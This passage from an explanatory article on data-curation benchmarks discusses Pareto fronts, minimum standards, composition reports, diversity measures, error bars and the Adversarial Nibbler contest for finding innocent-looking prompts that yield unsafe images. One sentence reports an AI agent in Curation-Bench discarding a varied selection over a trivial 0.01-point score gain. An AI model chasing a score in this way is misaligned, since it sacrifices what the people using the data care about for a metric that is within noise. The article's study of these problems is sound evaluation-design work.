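| English only | 70.36% | 43.84% |
| Mixed, two parts worldwide to one part English | 69.02% | 48.70% |
| Mixed, five parts worldwide to one part English | 68.92% | 49.68% |
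| Worldwide only | 68.23% | 49.46% |

Neither English-only nor worldwide-only data are on the Pareto front. Starting with some worldwide data gives better results on both tests than using English-only data, and a mixture with a little English does better on both than worldwide-only data. But the mixture's lead on landmarks is well within the noise and could easily reverse in another run, so a Pareto front needs error margins as much as an average does.

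This design rules out clearly inferior entries but often leaves many winners. Here, nine of the 17 recipes are on the Pareto front. If 20 entries had unrelated scores on two tests, between three and four would be on the front on average. With five tests, about 14 would be. An entry can also get onto the front by being best on one test and terrible on the rest. Users still have to choose among the winners, but they can see what they would give up with each choice.

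### Minimum standards before ranking

A leaderboard can set minimum standards that an entry must meet before its score counts. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) suggests this for search systems. Organisers would set a limit on response time or cost, then rank the systems within that limit by accuracy. The paper also discusses an accuracy threshold, which organisers could set at the best result from previous years.

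A data contest could set a minimum accuracy and then rank the qualifying entries by coverage. If the 17 recipes above had to reach 70% on ImageNet, eight would qualify. If those were ranked by landmark score, a mixture of five parts English-only data to one part worldwide data would win, with 70.28% on ImageNet and 46.43% on landmarks, and English-only data would come last among the eight. If the minimum were 69%, the mixture of one part English-only data to two parts worldwide data would win.

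Standards for the data itself are harder to set. Suppose a contest required every group's pass rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Based on the audit by Hong and colleagues, the CLIP score filter would meet this standard for gender (a ratio of about 0.86) but not for language (about 0.42). DataComp's best baseline would also fail for language because it keeps only English captions. Whether it should fail depends on whether the organisers want a multilingual dataset.

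Entrants have no reason to exceed a minimum. This matters more for coverage, where further improvement is nearly always useful, than for privacy, where a sensible standard might be that a good detector finds no passports or credit cards in the dataset. Noise also weakens a minimum. An entry exactly at the threshold passes a noisy check half the time, so an entrant with five independent attempts has a 97% chance of passing at least once. Organisers could limit attempts or require a safety margin.

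DataComp has a safety standard of this kind only in the Bring Your Own Data track, where entrants also fill in a checklist of safety steps, such as face blurring. The filtering track relies on the organisers' screening of the pool, and the later audits found that screening incomplete.

### Reports on what each filter kept

The organisers could also require a report on each entry's composition, with pass rates by language, region and type of website. This would have saved DataComp's auditors a lot of work, and it would cover filters that never win and that nobody audits.

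Much of this would take little work, because the organisers already provide the captions, web addresses and face locations for the pool, and a program could produce most of the report from an entry's list of IDs. Gadre and colleagues made one such report, a graph showing that the share of English captions rises as the CLIP score filter gets stricter. DataComp-LM's team published tools for checking a dataset's overlap with all of DataComp-LM's tests. But DataComp only encourages entrants to submit their lists of IDs, so the organisers would first have to make submitting them compulsory.

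Reports must count repeats, because entrants may list an item several times. Suppose a filter keeps all 100 photos from one region and 200 from elsewhere, but lists each of the 200 four times. The region supplies a third of the distinct photos but only 100 of the 900 training examples, or 11%. A report based on pass rates alone would make this dataset appear to favor the region.

Automatic labels for race and dialect are unreliable, so reports should start with properties that are easier to check, such as a caption's language, and include error rates for the rest. There is little evidence that publishing these figures would change what entrants do. The more certain benefit is that users could see what the data contains.

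### Can one number measure diversity?

A report could summarise diversity with a standard measure from ecology, the effective number of groups:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is one group's share of the data. Four regions with equal shares give D = 4. If a filter changes the shares to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, D falls to 1.9, so the data are about as varied as data drawn equally from two regions.

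A measure of balance across groups depends on which groups someone chose. For example, a dataset can be perfectly balanced across regions and still show only rich homes in each. Measures based on how much items differ from one another don't need groups, but they can give high scores to junk. Diversity measures were not the best predictors of benchmark scores in DataPrep-Bench, but a report would use them to track coverage, not to predict those scores.

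Pouget and colleagues propose testing the trained model instead, by measuring how accurately a photo's country can be predicted from the model's image vectors. On Crossmodal-3600, accuracy was 26% with the English-only models and about 34% with either kind of worldwide model, although caption matching on the same images had shown no significant difference. DataComp already includes a related task, Country211, in which models guess which of 211 countries a photo comes from. A model might do well at guessing countries by recognising number plates and shop signs, without getting better at anything people in those countries need.

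### Several scales and error bars

Repeated runs at more than one scale would show which leads are not due to chance and which filters work only at small scales. DataComp-VLM, by Farina and colleagues, offers several scales, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 6.25 to 200 billion training tokens.

DataComp's instructions warn that leaderboard scores can differ by up to 0.006 between runs with different random seeds. The organisers could treat entries whose scores differ by no more than this as tied and rank them by coverage. In Curation-Bench, an AI agent discarded a varied selection over a difference of 0.01 points. That selection could have won under a similar rule.

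Three runs at each of DataComp's two smallest scales would take roughly 130 hours on one A100 chip, assuming training time grows in proportion to the number of examples. One run at the largest scale takes over 40,000 chip-hours, so repeating it is unrealistic for most entrants. Entrants could also cheat by training with many seeds and reporting only the best three runs. To prevent this, the organisers would have to fix the seeds in advance or run the training themselves.

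### Do the new measures become targets too?

An imperfect measure may well be better than none, because in the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an attribute that people care about is at greatest risk when the objective leaves it out entirely. Goodhart's law still applies to any measure the organisers add. GeoDE, for example, covers only 40 types of object. If it counted for more, an entrant could collect photos of those 40 objects from every region and ignore everything else. That would still be an improvement for those regions, and a hidden test with different objects could reveal how narrow it was.

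The cost of running extra tests is a weaker objection. Kang and colleagues report that DataComp's 38 tasks take about two hours on one H100 chip for the model they used, or three minutes per task. Two hours is noticeable next to a four-hour training run at the smallest scale but negligible at the largest. Creating a good test, with photos and captions from people who live in the places it covers, costs much more than running one.

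The objection that no list of properties is complete is harder to answer. Every design so far, even a hidden family of tests, can measure only the properties that someone has thought of.

### Contests to find failures

One way to extend the list is to reward people for finding failures that nobody has thought of. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023) proposed a contest that does this, and Mazumder and colleagues made it one of the five DataPerf challenges. As in DataComp, the models were fixed and the participants supplied the data, in this case prompts for image generators. The aim was to find innocent-looking prompts that produced unsafe images. Ordinary text filters have trouble blocking such prompts, and users can enter them by accident.

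The contest had collected several hundred unique prompts by the time Mazumder and colleagues described it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) then released an annotated set of prompts as a public benchmark. Others can now test models for the failures that participants found, but developers can also fix the failures on those prompts without fixing similar ones. The results also depend on who takes part, since people are more likely to notice harms that affect them or that they know about.

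Adversarial Nibbler tested finished image generators and did not compare training datasets. A data contest could adapt the idea by publishing two models, one trained on the leading entry and one on the unfiltered pool. Participants would then look for inputs that the unfiltered model handles well and the leading one doesn't. Some differences would be due to chance, so the organisers would need to check them on models trained with other seeds. Failures that recurred would be good candidates for next year's tests.
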